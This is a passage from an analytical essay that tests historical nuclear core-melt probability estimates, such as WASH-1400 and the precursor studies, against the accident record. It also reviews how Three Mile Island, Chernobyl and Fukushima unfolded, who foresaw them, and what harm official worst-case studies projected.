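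His best evidence is a comparison of two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, that share a design and an owner. The original calculations estimated that an accident was about 13 times as likely at Watts Bar as at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, the ratio fell to two. If an analyst's choices can change the estimate that much, a stated uncertainty of a factor of five seems too small.

The NRC had its own doubts much earlier. A committee it appointed under the physicist Harold Lewis criticized WASH-1400 in 1978, and the NRC then announced that it did not regard the study's "numerical estimates of the overall risk" as reliable. Overall risk combines the chance of an accident with the casualties it would cause, so the announcement did not settle whether one in 20,000 was too high or too low. Six months before the core melted at Three Mile Island, the Lewis committee had also recommended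 applying the study's methods to things that had gone wrong at plants.

### Counting near misses

A precursor is an actual event that would have become an accident if one or more further failures had occurred. American plants have to report safety equipment failures to the NRC, so by 1979 there were many near misses to study. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) reviewed about 19,400 reports covering 1969 to 1979.

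1. They screened the reports for failed safety systems, multiple failures and unusual disturbances such as a complete loss of outside power. This left 529.
2. They checked each of these against the design of the plant and kept 169 as precursors.
3. They placed each precursor on an event tree and calculated the chance that the rest of the accident would have followed. Where a disturbance had occurred, this was the chance that the remaining safety systems would fail.
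4. Where a safety system had been out of order but nothing had called on it, they estimated how many disturbances to expect during that time, and multiplied by the chance that the backups would fail too.
5. They combined the results into a rate of severe core damage per reactor-year.

Suppose a plant's emergency feedwater pumps are out of order for a tenth of a year, and the plant loses its normal feedwater once a year on average. If the last means of cooling fails one time in 50, this precursor carries a one in 500 chance of core damage.

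Minarick and Kukielka took many of the failure rates from the same event reports, and some rest on very few cases. They also had to guess how often operators would rescue the situation. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues (1983), in *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497*, report that the chance of repair was set at 90 percent for a quick fix from the control room and 50 percent for a fix at the equipment itself. (The reviewers worked for the same company as Minarick and Kukielka, so "independent" is generous.)

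The result was between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004) gives a single figure of 2.3 per 1,000, or one per 430 reactor-years, which is 46 times the WASH-1400 rate.

But the 169 precursors included Three Mile Island, where a core did melt, and that accident accounted for about half of the estimate of 2.3 per 1,000. A 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California also contributed heavily. The estimate therefore described eleven years in which a core had melted, and was not a forecast. William Cottrell, who directed the centre that did the work, wrote in the preface that the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. Basin and colleagues warned against using it to draw inferences about the future.

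### Thirty times too high?

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, replied within months that the figure was 30 times too high, which implies roughly one melt per 13,000 reactor-years. *Interim Research Information Letter 136* (Minogue, 1983) explains how the institute reached that conclusion. Minogue ran the NRC's research office, which had sponsored the precursor work, so he was not neutral either.

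The institute extended the count of reactor-years into 1982 but added no precursors from the extra years, which artificially lowered the rate. It also objected that the event trees did not match the real equipment, that some precursors did not belong on the list, and that operators deserved more credit for improvising. These objections were reasonable, but after Minarick and Kukielka's team took the reviews into account, their range fell only to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years.

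Most importantly, the institute gave credit for repairs made after Three Mile Island and other accidents. Counting those repairs makes sense in a forecast, though it is wrong in an account of the 1970s. The NRC's staff also expected a large effect. Purple (1982), in *Board Notification*, told the agency's licensing boards that required modifications should remove about 85 percent of the risk in the precursor study. That would lower the rate from 2.3 melts per 1,000 reactor-years to one per 2,900.

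A second precursor study covered 1980 and 1981, when no core melted, and estimated 1.6 cases per 10,000 reactor-years. This figure can be tested as a forecast, but the fourteenfold drop from the first study probably exaggerates the improvement. Minogue thought that without Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and Rancho Seco, the first study's results were consistent with the average of the published plant risk studies, about 3 per 10,000. Much of the drop therefore occurred because the second study covered only two years, and those three events fell outside them.

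### How many cores have melted?

Nobody publishes an official list of core melts. Member states report incidents to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which makes the reports public for only 12 months. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, relied on lists from the *Guardian* newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool. They excluded military and experimental reactors and found four core melts at power reactors: near Dumfries in Scotland in 1967, Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, an industry account, also treats military and experimental accidents separately.

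Raju's list omits Dumfries but includes two partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, and one at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. He also counts the three reactors that melted at Fukushima separately. *General Conclusions*, a book chapter on nuclear risk, uses a still wider count of 11.

| Count | Core melts | Reactor-years | One melt per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Sweeting, to 2011 | 4 | 14,766 | 3,700 |
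| Raju, to 2012, Fukushima as one | 6 | 15,247 | 2,541 |
| Raju, to 2012, Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1,906 |
| *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 1,300 |

The choice of definition therefore changes the rate by a factor of nearly three. Small partial melts are easy to miss, and whether to count them is partly subjective.

There are good arguments for counting Fukushima as three meltdowns and for counting it as one, and the right count depends on its use. Raju points out that each of the three reactors adds its own operating time to the total number of reactor-years, so each should count when it melts. Rose and Sweeting reply, in effect, that one earthquake and tsunami caused all three meltdowns, and the usual statistics assume independent accidents. Counting three is right for estimating the chance that a particular reactor will melt next year, but counting one is right for estimating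 how often the world will have a meltdown disaster. One is also the right count for judging how much confidence to place in the rate, because treating the three meltdowns as independent evidence would make the rate look better established than it is.

### The 1975 estimate against the record

At one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011 should have produced 14,766 / 20,000 = 0.74 accidents. There were four. The Poisson distribution, which describes rare independent events, gives the chance of exactly *x* accidents when the expected number is λ:

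*P*(*x*) = *e*^(−λ) λ^*x* / *x*!

With λ = 0.74, the chance of no accidents is 48 percent, of one 35 percent, of two 13 percent, of three 3 percent, and of four or more about 0.7 percent. If the 1975 rate had been right for the whole world, a record this bad would have been very unlikely.

Rose and Sweeting use the same formula in reverse to find the lowest and highest accident rates consistent with four accidents. If the expected number were 1.09, the chance of four or more would be 2.5 percent, and if it were 10.24, the chance of four or fewer would also be 2.5 percent. Dividing the reactor-years by these two numbers gives a 95 percent confidence interval from one melt in 13,548 reactor-years to one in 1,442, and the WASH-1400 figure lies outside it.

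But this test is harsh on Rasmussen's team, who studied American water-cooled reactors. The Dumfries and Chernobyl reactors were of other types, and the Dumfries accident happened eight years before the forecast. Even without Dumfries, there were three accidents when the forecast implied about 0.7, and the chance of three or more was 3 percent. The United States alone had accumulated 3,731 reactor-years by 2011, for which the 1975 rate implies 0.19 accidents. There was one, and the chance of at least one was 17 percent, so the American record is weak evidence against the estimate.

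The calculated rates were further off for large releases of radioactivity than for melts. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) uses the most cautious figures in general use for water-cooled reactors, which are one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years and one large early release in 100,000. At those rates, there should have been about one damaged core and about 0.1 large releases so far. There have been three to five damaged cores and two to four large releases, depending on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. Chernobyl is a poor test here too, but the figures do apply to Fukushima, whose reactors were water-cooled.

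Manufacturers have since quoted much lower rates of core damage. Raju cites about one in 1.4 million reactor-years for Areva's French design, one in 2 million for an American design and one in 10 million for Russian reactors in India. He calculates that, given eight melts, the chance that the true rate for reactors in general is as low as one in 10 million is 4 in 10^24. He also argues that no plausible improvement in safety over time could reconcile the manufacturers' rates with the record. Still, the manufacturers were describing new designs, so melts at old plants cannot directly refute their claims. The melts do give good reason to doubt that the manufacturers' method is precise enough to support a figure like Areva's, which was stated to three digits.

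### Forecasts made after accidents

Since the end of 2011, the world's roughly 440 reactors have run for about 6,500 more reactor-years without another core melt. At Rose and Sweeting's rate of one accident per 3,700 reactor-years, the expected number in that time would be 1.8, and the chance of none would be 17 percent. Adding these years to their data lowers the rate to about one per 5,300 reactor-years, with an interval from one per 2,100 to one per 19,500.

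Rose and Sweeting (2016) stated their forecast more strikingly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, writing that more than one core melt could occur worldwide within the next decade. The decade ended in March 2026 without one. Their own estimated melt rate implied only about a one-in-three chance of two or more, so the forecast leaned towards alarm. But the same rate implied a 30 percent chance of none, so the outcome hardly refutes the forecast.

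Their longer forecast was 2.99 core melts in 25 years, with an interval from 0.82 to 7.7. That interval is for the expected number of melts, and the actual number can vary more. For example, if the expected number is 0.82, there is a 44 percent chance of no melts in 25 years.

Other forecasts made after Fukushima are just as hard to fault so far. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, reports a calculation from the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry of one major accident every 10 to 20 years. At that rate, the chance of 15 years without one was between 22 and 47 percent. In *A civil super-Manhattan project in nuclear research* (2015), Didier Sornette, a specialist in extreme risks, gave a 50 percent chance of an event at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 12 years. That period ends in 2027, but a single forecast at even odds is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, whatever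 the outcome.

Extrapolating the accident rate through 1986, the year of Chernobyl, would have greatly overestimated the number of later accidents. Rose and Sweeting count three core-melt accidents by the end of that year, in what must have been about 3,900 reactor-years, or one per 1,300. At that rate, the roughly 17,400 reactor-years since then would have produced 13 accidents, but there was only one, at Fukushima.

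Part of the problem is that a disaster prompts people to calculate the rate, and they then include that disaster. If Rose and Sweeting had stopped counting at the end of 2010, they would have found three melts and a rate of about one in 4,800 instead of one in 3,700. This problem is worse in the first precursor study, because its period ended in the year of Three Mile Island. Anyone who took 2.3 per 1,000 as a forecast would have expected about ten American meltdowns between 1985 and 2026.

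| Estimate | One melt per | Period scored | Expected | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-1400 (1975) | 20,000 | US, to 2011 | 0.2 | 1 |
| WASH-1400 (1975) | 20,000 | World, to 2011 | 0.7 | 4 |
| First precursor study, misread as a forecast | 430 | US, 1985–2026 | 10 | 0 |
| Industry's reply (1982) | 13,000 | US, 1985–2026 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second precursor study | 6,250 | US, 1985–2026 | 0.7 | 0 |
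| Extrapolation from Chernobyl | 1,300 | World, 1987–2026 | 13 | 1 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 3,700 | World, 2012–2026 | 1.8 | 0 |

The American record since 1985, roughly 4,200 reactor-years without a core melt, is too short to show whether the second precursor study or the industry's estimate was more accurate. The worldwide record is more informative, although neither estimate was meant to cover Soviet reactors. Over about 18,000 reactor-years since 1985, the precursor study's rate implies 2.9 accidents and the industry's implies 1.4. There were two, Chernobyl and Fukushima, so the estimates are equally close in proportional terms. If Fukushima's three melted reactors are counted separately, the total is four and the precursor study is closer.

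The industry's figure therefore did well as a forecast, although it poorly matched the record of the decade it was supposed to correct. The United States had fewer than 1,000 reactor-years of operation when the core at Three Mile Island melted.

### Did operators learn?

Extrapolations from past accidents would also come out too high if reactors had become safer. There is some evidence that they did, since three of the four melts happened in the first 3,900 reactor-years and only one in the next 17,400. If the rate had never changed, the chance of three or more happening that early would be about 2 percent. But this calculation splits the record just after Chernobyl, which makes the later period look safer. Splitting it a year earlier raises the chance to 13 percent.

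Smaller incidents are more common, so Rose and Sweeting used them to look for learning, testing whether the incident rate fell as reactor-years accumulated. The *Guardian* list, with 16 incidents, showed no significant change from about one per 1,000 reactor-years, but with so few incidents, the result is compatible with anything from a sixfold fall to a nearly fourfold rise. Sovacool's list is several times longer and showed a fall from 10 incidents per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. Operating experience grew more than 150-fold over the same period, so learning was slow at best.

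The incident lists may be unreliable. Sovacool's list has 54 American incidents, but at the rate recorded in other countries it would have about 15. Either American plants were much worse, or American regulators and journalists recorded more of what went wrong. If small incidents from the early decades are also more likely to be missing, safety improved more than the lists show.

The number of American precursors with more than a one in a million chance of leading to core damage also fell, from 33 in 1987 to five in 1997. Sattison cautions against reading a trend into such figures, because the NRC kept changing how it selected and modelled the events.

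Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) used a larger dataset and measured accidents by cost in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*. The rate of events costing more than 20 million dollars fell from the 1970s onward, dropped significantly after Chernobyl, and then levelled off at 2 to 3 per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one a year worldwide. Their 2016 follow-up, *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, attributes the decline to better technology and practice, and reports that moderate to large events have been less common since Three Mile Island.

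The most expensive accidents did not shrink in the same way. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60 percent of the damage from all 174 accidents in the 2015 dataset. Operators had far more chances to learn from ordinary breakdowns than from disasters of that size, so the decline in ordinary accidents is weak evidence about the chance of another Fukushima.

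## Did the critics foresee how the accidents would happen?

In their most detailed warning, the critics expected a large cooling pipe to break and the emergency cooling system to fail. That accident has never happened at a commercial plant. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all began differently. Before each one, someone inside the industry, or a specialist close to it, had noticed an important weakness.

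### Would the water reach the core?

When a main cooling pipe breaks, the water in the reactor turns to steam and rushes out in well under a minute. In a pressurised-water reactor, the emergency system then pumps new water in through the unbroken inlet pipes. This water has to run down the gap between the vessel wall and the core, turn at the bottom and rise through the fuel. Critics argued that it might never reach the fuel, because steam coming up the gap could sweep it round to the broken pipe and out. Something like this had happened in the small Idaho tests of 1970 and 1971.

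They also worried about the cladding, the thin zirconium tubes that hold the fuel. Hot cladding swells and can block the channels between the rods. In industry experiments it swelled by 60 percent at most, but researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that the swelling might exceed 100 percent. Hot zirconium also reacts with steam and turns brittle, so the core could crumble into a mass that water cannot get through. Manufacturers saw no danger below about 1,480 °C. Oak Ridge found serious embrittlement after two minutes at 1,370 °C, or 35 minutes at 1,070 °C.

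The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) concluded that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" after a large pipe break. The AEC's hearings on its cooling rules ran from January 1972 to July 1973 and filled 22,380 pages of transcript. Ford and Kendall (1974) describe a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, with UCS as its technical arm. Ford had no training in nuclear technology, but he learned enough to question Milton Shaw, the head of the AEC's reactor research. Shaw repeatedly could not name the experiments behind his claims.

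Many of the doubts came from the government's own experts. *Three Mile Island* (2019), a history of the 1979 accident and the disputes before it, treats this as the main revelation of the hearings. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, wrote to the AEC's chairman that he had a "basic distrust of very elaborate calculations of complex situations", especially when nobody had checked them with full-scale experiments. Most of the experts who agreed with him thought that the computer programs were too unproven to show how large the safety margin was, not that the AEC's rules were indefensible.

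The AEC's final rules, issued in December 1973, lowered the maximum cladding temperature from 1,260 to 1,204 °C and required designs in which swelling of the cladding could not prevent cooling. The staff expected the rules to reduce some plants' power by as much as 20 percent. Kendall called the changes "merely cosmetic" and wanted power reduced by 50 percent or more.

### The LOFT tests

The government had been planning since the early 1960s to settle such questions with the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a 50-megawatt reactor in Idaho where operators would simulate a broken pipe. The first test with a nuclear core was scheduled for 1971 but took place in December 1978, when more than 60 commercial reactors were already operating in the country.

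*Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (Leach and Linebarger, 1979) describes a test that simulated a complete break in an inlet pipe, with part of the emergency cooling system out of action. The cladding heated to 516 °C in about six seconds. Then water swept back through the core and cooled it before any emergency water had arrived. A second test at higher power peaked at 641 °C. The computer program had predicted the initial heating but not the early cooling. The researchers adjusted it until it reproduced the first test, but it then failed to predict the same cooling in the second.

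The early cooling happened partly because the main pumps kept running. In a later, harsher test, the operators stopped the pumps when the break began, and the cladding reached 804 °C. The emergency system still cooled the fuel within 65 seconds. Modro, Aksan and colleagues concluded in *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (1989) that the core heated much less than expected, that the emergency system worked even with parts of it disabled, and that only a small part of its water escaped through the break.

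The critics were therefore right that the programs were unreliable, but the programs turned out to overstate the danger rather than understate it. The AEC was right about the outcome, although it had too little evidence in 1971 for the confidence it expressed. LOFT was far smaller than a commercial reactor and did not test the rudimentary systems in the oldest plants. The critics deserve some credit for the later systems. A Westinghouse official told Ford privately that the hearings were having a "good effect", and the company redesigned its fuel to run cooler in an accident.

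### A candle at Browns Ferry

Emergency cooling did fail at a commercial plant in March 1975, but the cause was a fire, not a broken pipe. Workers at Browns Ferry in Alabama were using a candle flame to find air leaks where electrical cables ran through a wall of the reactor building. A draught pulled the flame into the foam sealant, which was more flammable than the design allowed, and the fire spread. Staff feared that water would cause short circuits, so they did not use it for hours, and the fire burned for about seven hours.

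The fire destroyed about 2,000 cables, cutting power to valves, pumps and instruments. One reactor lost all its emergency core cooling, and a second lost part of its own. Both shut down successfully, and other equipment kept their cores covered with water.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several safeguards at once, as the tsunami later did to Fukushima's generators. Ford had a point in remarking that "one electrician with a candle" might have refuted the industry's claims about safety systems, and so did the NRC in replying that the plant had survived because it had so many layers of protection.

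Fire was not one of the main safety issues that regulators and critics had been arguing about. The closest thing to a warning was a series of small fires started by candles at the plant, which workers had easily put out. After the larger fire, the NRC concentrated on design and materials and paid less attention to training and communication, even though the control-room telephones had gone dead during it.

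### Three Mile Island

The 1979 accident began with a minor fault that plants are built to handle.

1. At 4:00 a.m. on 28 March, pumps in a water-purifying system stopped. This stopped the supply of water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor's own cooling water. Backup pumps started, but someone had left two valves in their lines closed.
2. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should have closed again about ten seconds after it opened, but it stuck, and cooling water poured out.
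3. A light on the control panel was off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. In fact the light showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open.
4. No instrument showed how much water was in the core. The operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system. That level was rising because water was flowing through the tank towards the open valve.
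5. About two minutes into the accident, the emergency pumps started and supplied enough water to replace the loss. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill up. They shut off one pump and sharply throttled the other.
6. More than an hour later they also turned off the main coolant pumps, which were shaking violently. The top of the core was soon exposed to steam. A newly arrived supervisor had the leak closed off at 6:22 a.m., after more than a third of the water had escaped. About half the core melted.

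The emergency cooling system, the subject of two years of hearings, worked until the operators throttled it back.

Two local groups had opposed the plant's operating licence, calling its evacuation plans "inadequate and unworkable" and later arguing that a plane using the nearby Harrisburg airport might hit the reactor. In October 1978 another critic, David Comey, accused the NRC of "not acting fast enough to avert a pipe rupture" that would lead to a meltdown and major casualties. A meltdown occurred within six months, but without a pipe rupture or major casualties. Two days before the accident, the president of the company that ran the plant wrote in a local newspaper that its operation placed "top priority on safety".

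The specific warning came from another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, where the same type of valve stuck open in September 1977. Its reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, and its operators also turned off emergency pumps because they misjudged conditions in the core. After 22 minutes, one of them realized the valve was open and closed a backup valve. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent of full power, which made the mistake much less dangerous.

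Safety engineers at Babcock and Wilcox thought it "quite possible, perhaps probable" that under other conditions the operators' decision to cut off emergency cooling would have led to a serious loss of coolant. They drafted a memorandum telling plant owners not to do this, but the company never sent them that guidance. NRC investigators concluded that the event did not reveal a problem at other plants. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, disagreed. He took his concerns about Davis-Besse's management up through the agency and met two of the commissioners in early March 1979. On 29 March, the day after the core melted at Three Mile Island, one of them asked the staff for a report.

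The operators do not deserve most of the blame. Mike Derivan, who was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, argues this in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. In May 1979 the LOFT team simulated a small leak at the top of the pressuriser and confirmed that the pressuriser was misleading. The tank filled after water began to boil elsewhere in the system, and the gauge read higher than the true level. Leach and Linebarger added that the programs for small leaks needed more work before they could match those for large breaks. Years of argument about large breaks had probably drawn attention away from small ones.

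### Chernobyl

The Soviet RBMK reactor at Chernobyl had two design flaws that made it unstable at low power. In an American water-cooled reactor, losing water slows the chain reaction, because the water slows down neutrons so that they can split more uranium. In the RBMK, blocks of graphite did most of the slowing, and the water mainly absorbed neutrons. If some of the water boiled away, fewer neutrons were absorbed and the reaction sped up. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient.

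The other flaw was in the control rods that stop the reaction. Each rod had a length of graphite attached below it, and when the rod was fully raised, there was a 1.25-metre column of water beneath the graphite. As the rod came down, the graphite first pushed out this water, which briefly increased the reaction in that part of the core. Trying to shut down the reactor could therefore increase its power for the first few seconds.

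*Nuclear Reactor Accidents*, a textbook chapter, describes how a safety test in April 1986 exposed both flaws. The staff wanted to show that a slowing turbine could power the pumps for the few seconds before backup generators started. They disconnected the emergency cooling system for the test, but then had to wait about nine hours because the grid needed the reactor's electricity. When they resumed, power fell much too low. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, then built up, and the operators withdrew more control rods than the guidelines allowed to compensate. They went ahead with the test anyway, and water in the core began to boil. Thirty-six seconds into the test, they tried to shut the reactor down. Power surged within three seconds, and two explosions tore the building open.

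Soviet designers knew about the void coefficient. Russian experts told the physicist Richard Wilson that they had accepted it to save money on the graphite, and that strict operating rules were supposed to keep the reactor safe at low power. A 1992 international review of the Chernobyl accident recorded that engineers had also measured the rod problem in 1983, during start-up tests at Ignalina in Lithuania. The design institute told other RBMK plants that it planned changes, but Chernobyl had not received them by 1986, and its operators' instructions did not explain the danger.

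Western critics could say little about any of this, because Soviet secrecy kept the details from them and from many of the people running the reactors.

### Fukushima

At Fukushima, the earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off outside power. The reactors shut down and the backup generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 or 15 metres high flooded the plant. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had planned for a tsunami of less than 6 metres. The water knocked out generators, switchgear and batteries, and three cores melted.

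Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a seismologist at Kobe University, had warned of this kind of accident in the Japanese journal *Kagaku* in 1997. He coined the term *genpatsu-shinsai* for an earthquake and a nuclear disaster that strike together and make each other worse. He argued that a single earthquake could disable both a plant's outside power and its backups and lead to a meltdown. His main example was Hamaoka, a plant in a region where seismologists expected a great earthquake, and he was mostly concerned with shaking, so his warning was not a forecast about Fukushima.

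TEPCO itself came closer to foreseeing the Fukushima accident. In 2002 a government earthquake panel said that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the offshore trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used this finding to calculate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the plant. Management regarded the figure as hypothetical and asked for further study instead of building defences. The company reported the estimate to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

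### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general reason to expect disasters that nobody had planned for. *Normal Accidents* (1984) classifies technologies by how complex and how tightly coupled they are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not intend and operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another quickly, leaving people little time to think. Perrow argued that in a system with both properties, several small failures will sooner or later combine into a large accident. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the way the system is built, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since they add complexity. He rated nuclear plants as both highly complex and tightly coupled, and recommended abandoning them.

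Perrow made his prediction in a chapter titled "Why We Have Not Had More TMIs—But Will Soon". He argued that large plants had not yet run long enough for their potential failures to appear. The Chernobyl accident two years later fits the prediction, but Perrow didn't specify how soon he meant, and no American core has melted in the four decades since. Under the scoring rules used for other warnings here, he gets credit for identifying the hazard but very little for predicting its frequency.

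Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems with remarkably few failures. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a utility with a nuclear plant. They called such organisations high-reliability organisations. People in them train constantly, check one another's work and report their own mistakes without fear of punishment, and whoever knows most takes charge in an emergency. The researchers did not claim that these practices were easy or would prevent every accident.

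Three Mile Island fits Perrow's theory best, because minor faults combined into something that experienced operators could not understand for two hours. But much the same sequence had already happened at Davis-Besse, and engineers had drawn the right lesson from it, so a few people outside the control room could have foreseen the accident. This supports the Berkeley researchers, who consider passing on such lessons a large part of safety. Chernobyl and Fukushima fit Perrow's theory less well, because in both cases people in the responsible organisations knew of a serious weakness and did not fix it.

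### Did insiders see more clearly?

These cases broadly suggest that outside critics were right to expect serious accidents, while insiders and specialists knew more about how those accidents would start. This is partly because outsiders could not read an internal memorandum at Babcock and Wilcox, test a Soviet control rod or see TEPCO's calculations. Insiders had the details, but managers and regulators decided whether to act, and they had reasons to wait.

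Several cases do not fit this pattern. The critics' warning about emergency cooling was as specific as any in this history and relied on experiments by insiders, but the LOFT tests contradicted its main prediction. At Browns Ferry, neither side seems to have foreseen the fire. Ishibashi was a specialist, but he worked outside the nuclear industry and published his warning. Insiders also produced much of the false reassurance, including the NRC's finding that the Davis-Besse incident raised no general problem.

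The insiders' record also looks better in hindsight than it did at the time. In early 1979 the NRC had a list of 133 general safety tasks, 20 of which it considered potentially significant for risk. Experts had raised alarms about shrinking fuel pellets, cracked pipes and control systems that might fail to stop a reactor, and none of these has melted a core at an American commercial plant. Some of those alarms were probably exaggerated, but others led to repairs, so the absence of a later disaster doesn't show that a warning was wrong. In 1975, for example, the NRC shut down 23 reactors to inspect them for cracked pipes. Creswell's warning stands out now because of the accident at Three Mile Island, but in March 1979 the commissioners had many other safety concerns to consider.

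## How much harm did the accidents do?

Opponents of nuclear power expected a bad accident to kill thousands of people within weeks, and several official studies gave estimates of that size. Nobody outside the plants and their emergency crews is known to have died of acute radiation sickness after a power reactor accident. But projections of the cancer deaths from Chernobyl range from about 4,000 to 60,000, and the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents together forced about half a million people from their homes.

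### The official worst cases

In 1957 Congress was preparing a law on insurance for reactor accidents and wanted to know how bad one could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the harm in a report known as WASH-740. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* lists the report's worst case as 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage.

The Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (WASH-740) assumed that several things went wrong at once. The cooling water escaped suddenly, and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). It placed the reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city (WISE International), but assumed only 500 megawatts of heat, about a sixth of what a large plant now produces. Experts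 polled by the AEC put the chance of such an accident at around one in a million per reactor-year, though the AEC admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

In 1964 a congressional committee asked for an update, which Wellock calls a major mistake. Reactors had grown and held more radioactive material, so the estimated worst case rose to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion in damage. The AEC tried to soften this by estimating the probability of a major accident. One contractor concluded only that it was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second method gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion. The AEC's staff judged the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

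The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave consequences and probabilities together in WASH-1400, the 1975 study:

| Chance per reactor-year | Early deaths | Early illnesses | Later cancer deaths per year | Square miles evacuated long-term | Damage ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (any core melt) | under 1 | under 1 | under 1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 1 in 1 million | under 1 | 300 | 170 | 130 | 0.9 |
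| 1 in 10 million | 110 | 3,000 | 460 | 250 | 3 |
| 1 in 100 million | 900 | 14,000 | 860 | 290 | 8 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3,300 | 45,000 | 1,500 | 290 | 14 |

The cancer deaths would continue for about 30 years, so the last row implies 45,000 cancer deaths, compared with 3,300 early deaths. Yet the study's best-known comparison, which found that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 Americans, counted only early deaths because, according to a footnote, no figures for delayed deaths existed for the other hazards. This left out nearly all the expected deaths, which for 100 reactors averaged 0.003 early deaths and about two delayed ones per year of operation. The study also assumed a 1 percent risk of fatal cancer per 1,000 millisieverts, a fifth of the current figure.

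The largest estimates came from *Technical guidance for siting criteria development*, a 1982 study by Sandia National Laboratories to help the NRC decide where plants should be built. Sandia calculated the effects of a very large radioactive release at 91 American sites. On 1 November 1982, the *Washington Post* printed the highest value for each site, including 100,000 early deaths at Salem in New Jersey and 50,000 at Indian Point near New York.

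The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Description of Risk and Risk Extremes in Sandia Siting Study* (1982) breaks those peaks down into steps:

1. A core melts on a large scale: one in 10,000 per reactor-year.
2. The melt causes a very large release: one in 10.
3. The release causes at least one early death: one in 10.
4. The worst combination of weather and population occurs: one in 1,000.

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to one in a billion per reactor-year. The printout for one site, Allens Creek in Texas, shows how unusual a peak is. Even after a very large release, the chance of any early death was only 11 percent. The average was 31 deaths, and the peak was 7,410, with a probability of about one in 40,000.

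Sandia National Laboratories' *Comments on Washington Post / Wire Service Reports* (1982) objected that the newspaper had taken its figures from raw computer output that Sandia had deliberately left out of its report. The calculation also used a standard reactor for every site instead of the actual one, and might have overstated the release tenfold or more. People die of radiation sickness only if they absorb a large dose quickly, so a release one-tenth the size would cut average early deaths at least a hundredfold.

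Sandia and the NRC were defending themselves, and their probabilities for the first two steps now look optimistic. The actual rate so far is closer to one core melt per 5,000 reactor-years, and two of the four accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, led to large releases. Using those rates would raise the probability of a peak from one in a billion to about one in 100 million. Engineers have no reason to be optimistic about the last step, which depends on wind and rain.

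### How the critics used these figures

WASH-740 became the "favorite reading of antinuclear critics", in Wellock's words, and an AEC chairman called it an albatross around the agency's neck. Nader warned of death and disease for hundreds of thousands of people, which was not far above the 145,000 deaths and injuries in the study's unpublished update. *Rasmussen and the CANDU Reactor*, by CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, quotes the bottom row of WASH-1400's table as the study's worst case.

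The critics' large numbers had real sources, but the critics often left out the conditions attached to them. Lochbaum reprinted Sandia's peak figures in 2000 and wrote that an accident could kill more people than the Nagasaki bomb. That fairly describes the Salem figure, but he also wrote that "in all cases" an accident was estimated to cause hundreds to thousands of immediate deaths, which is wrong. By the NRC's figures, 99 of every 100 core melts would cause no immediate deaths. CCNR reprinted the same table and added its own figures in brackets, which were three to four times higher.

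### Three Mile Island

About two million people lived near enough to Three Mile Island to receive some radiation from the 1979 accident. Official estimates put their average dose at about 0.01 millisieverts and the highest possible dose at the plant's boundary at under 1 millisievert.

The collective dose, which is the average dose multiplied by the number of people, was 0.00001 sieverts × 2,000,000 people = 20 person-sieverts. At a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer per sievert, that dose would be expected to cause one death. Residents sued, believing the doses had been much higher, but a federal judge dismissed their claims in 1996 for lack of evidence.

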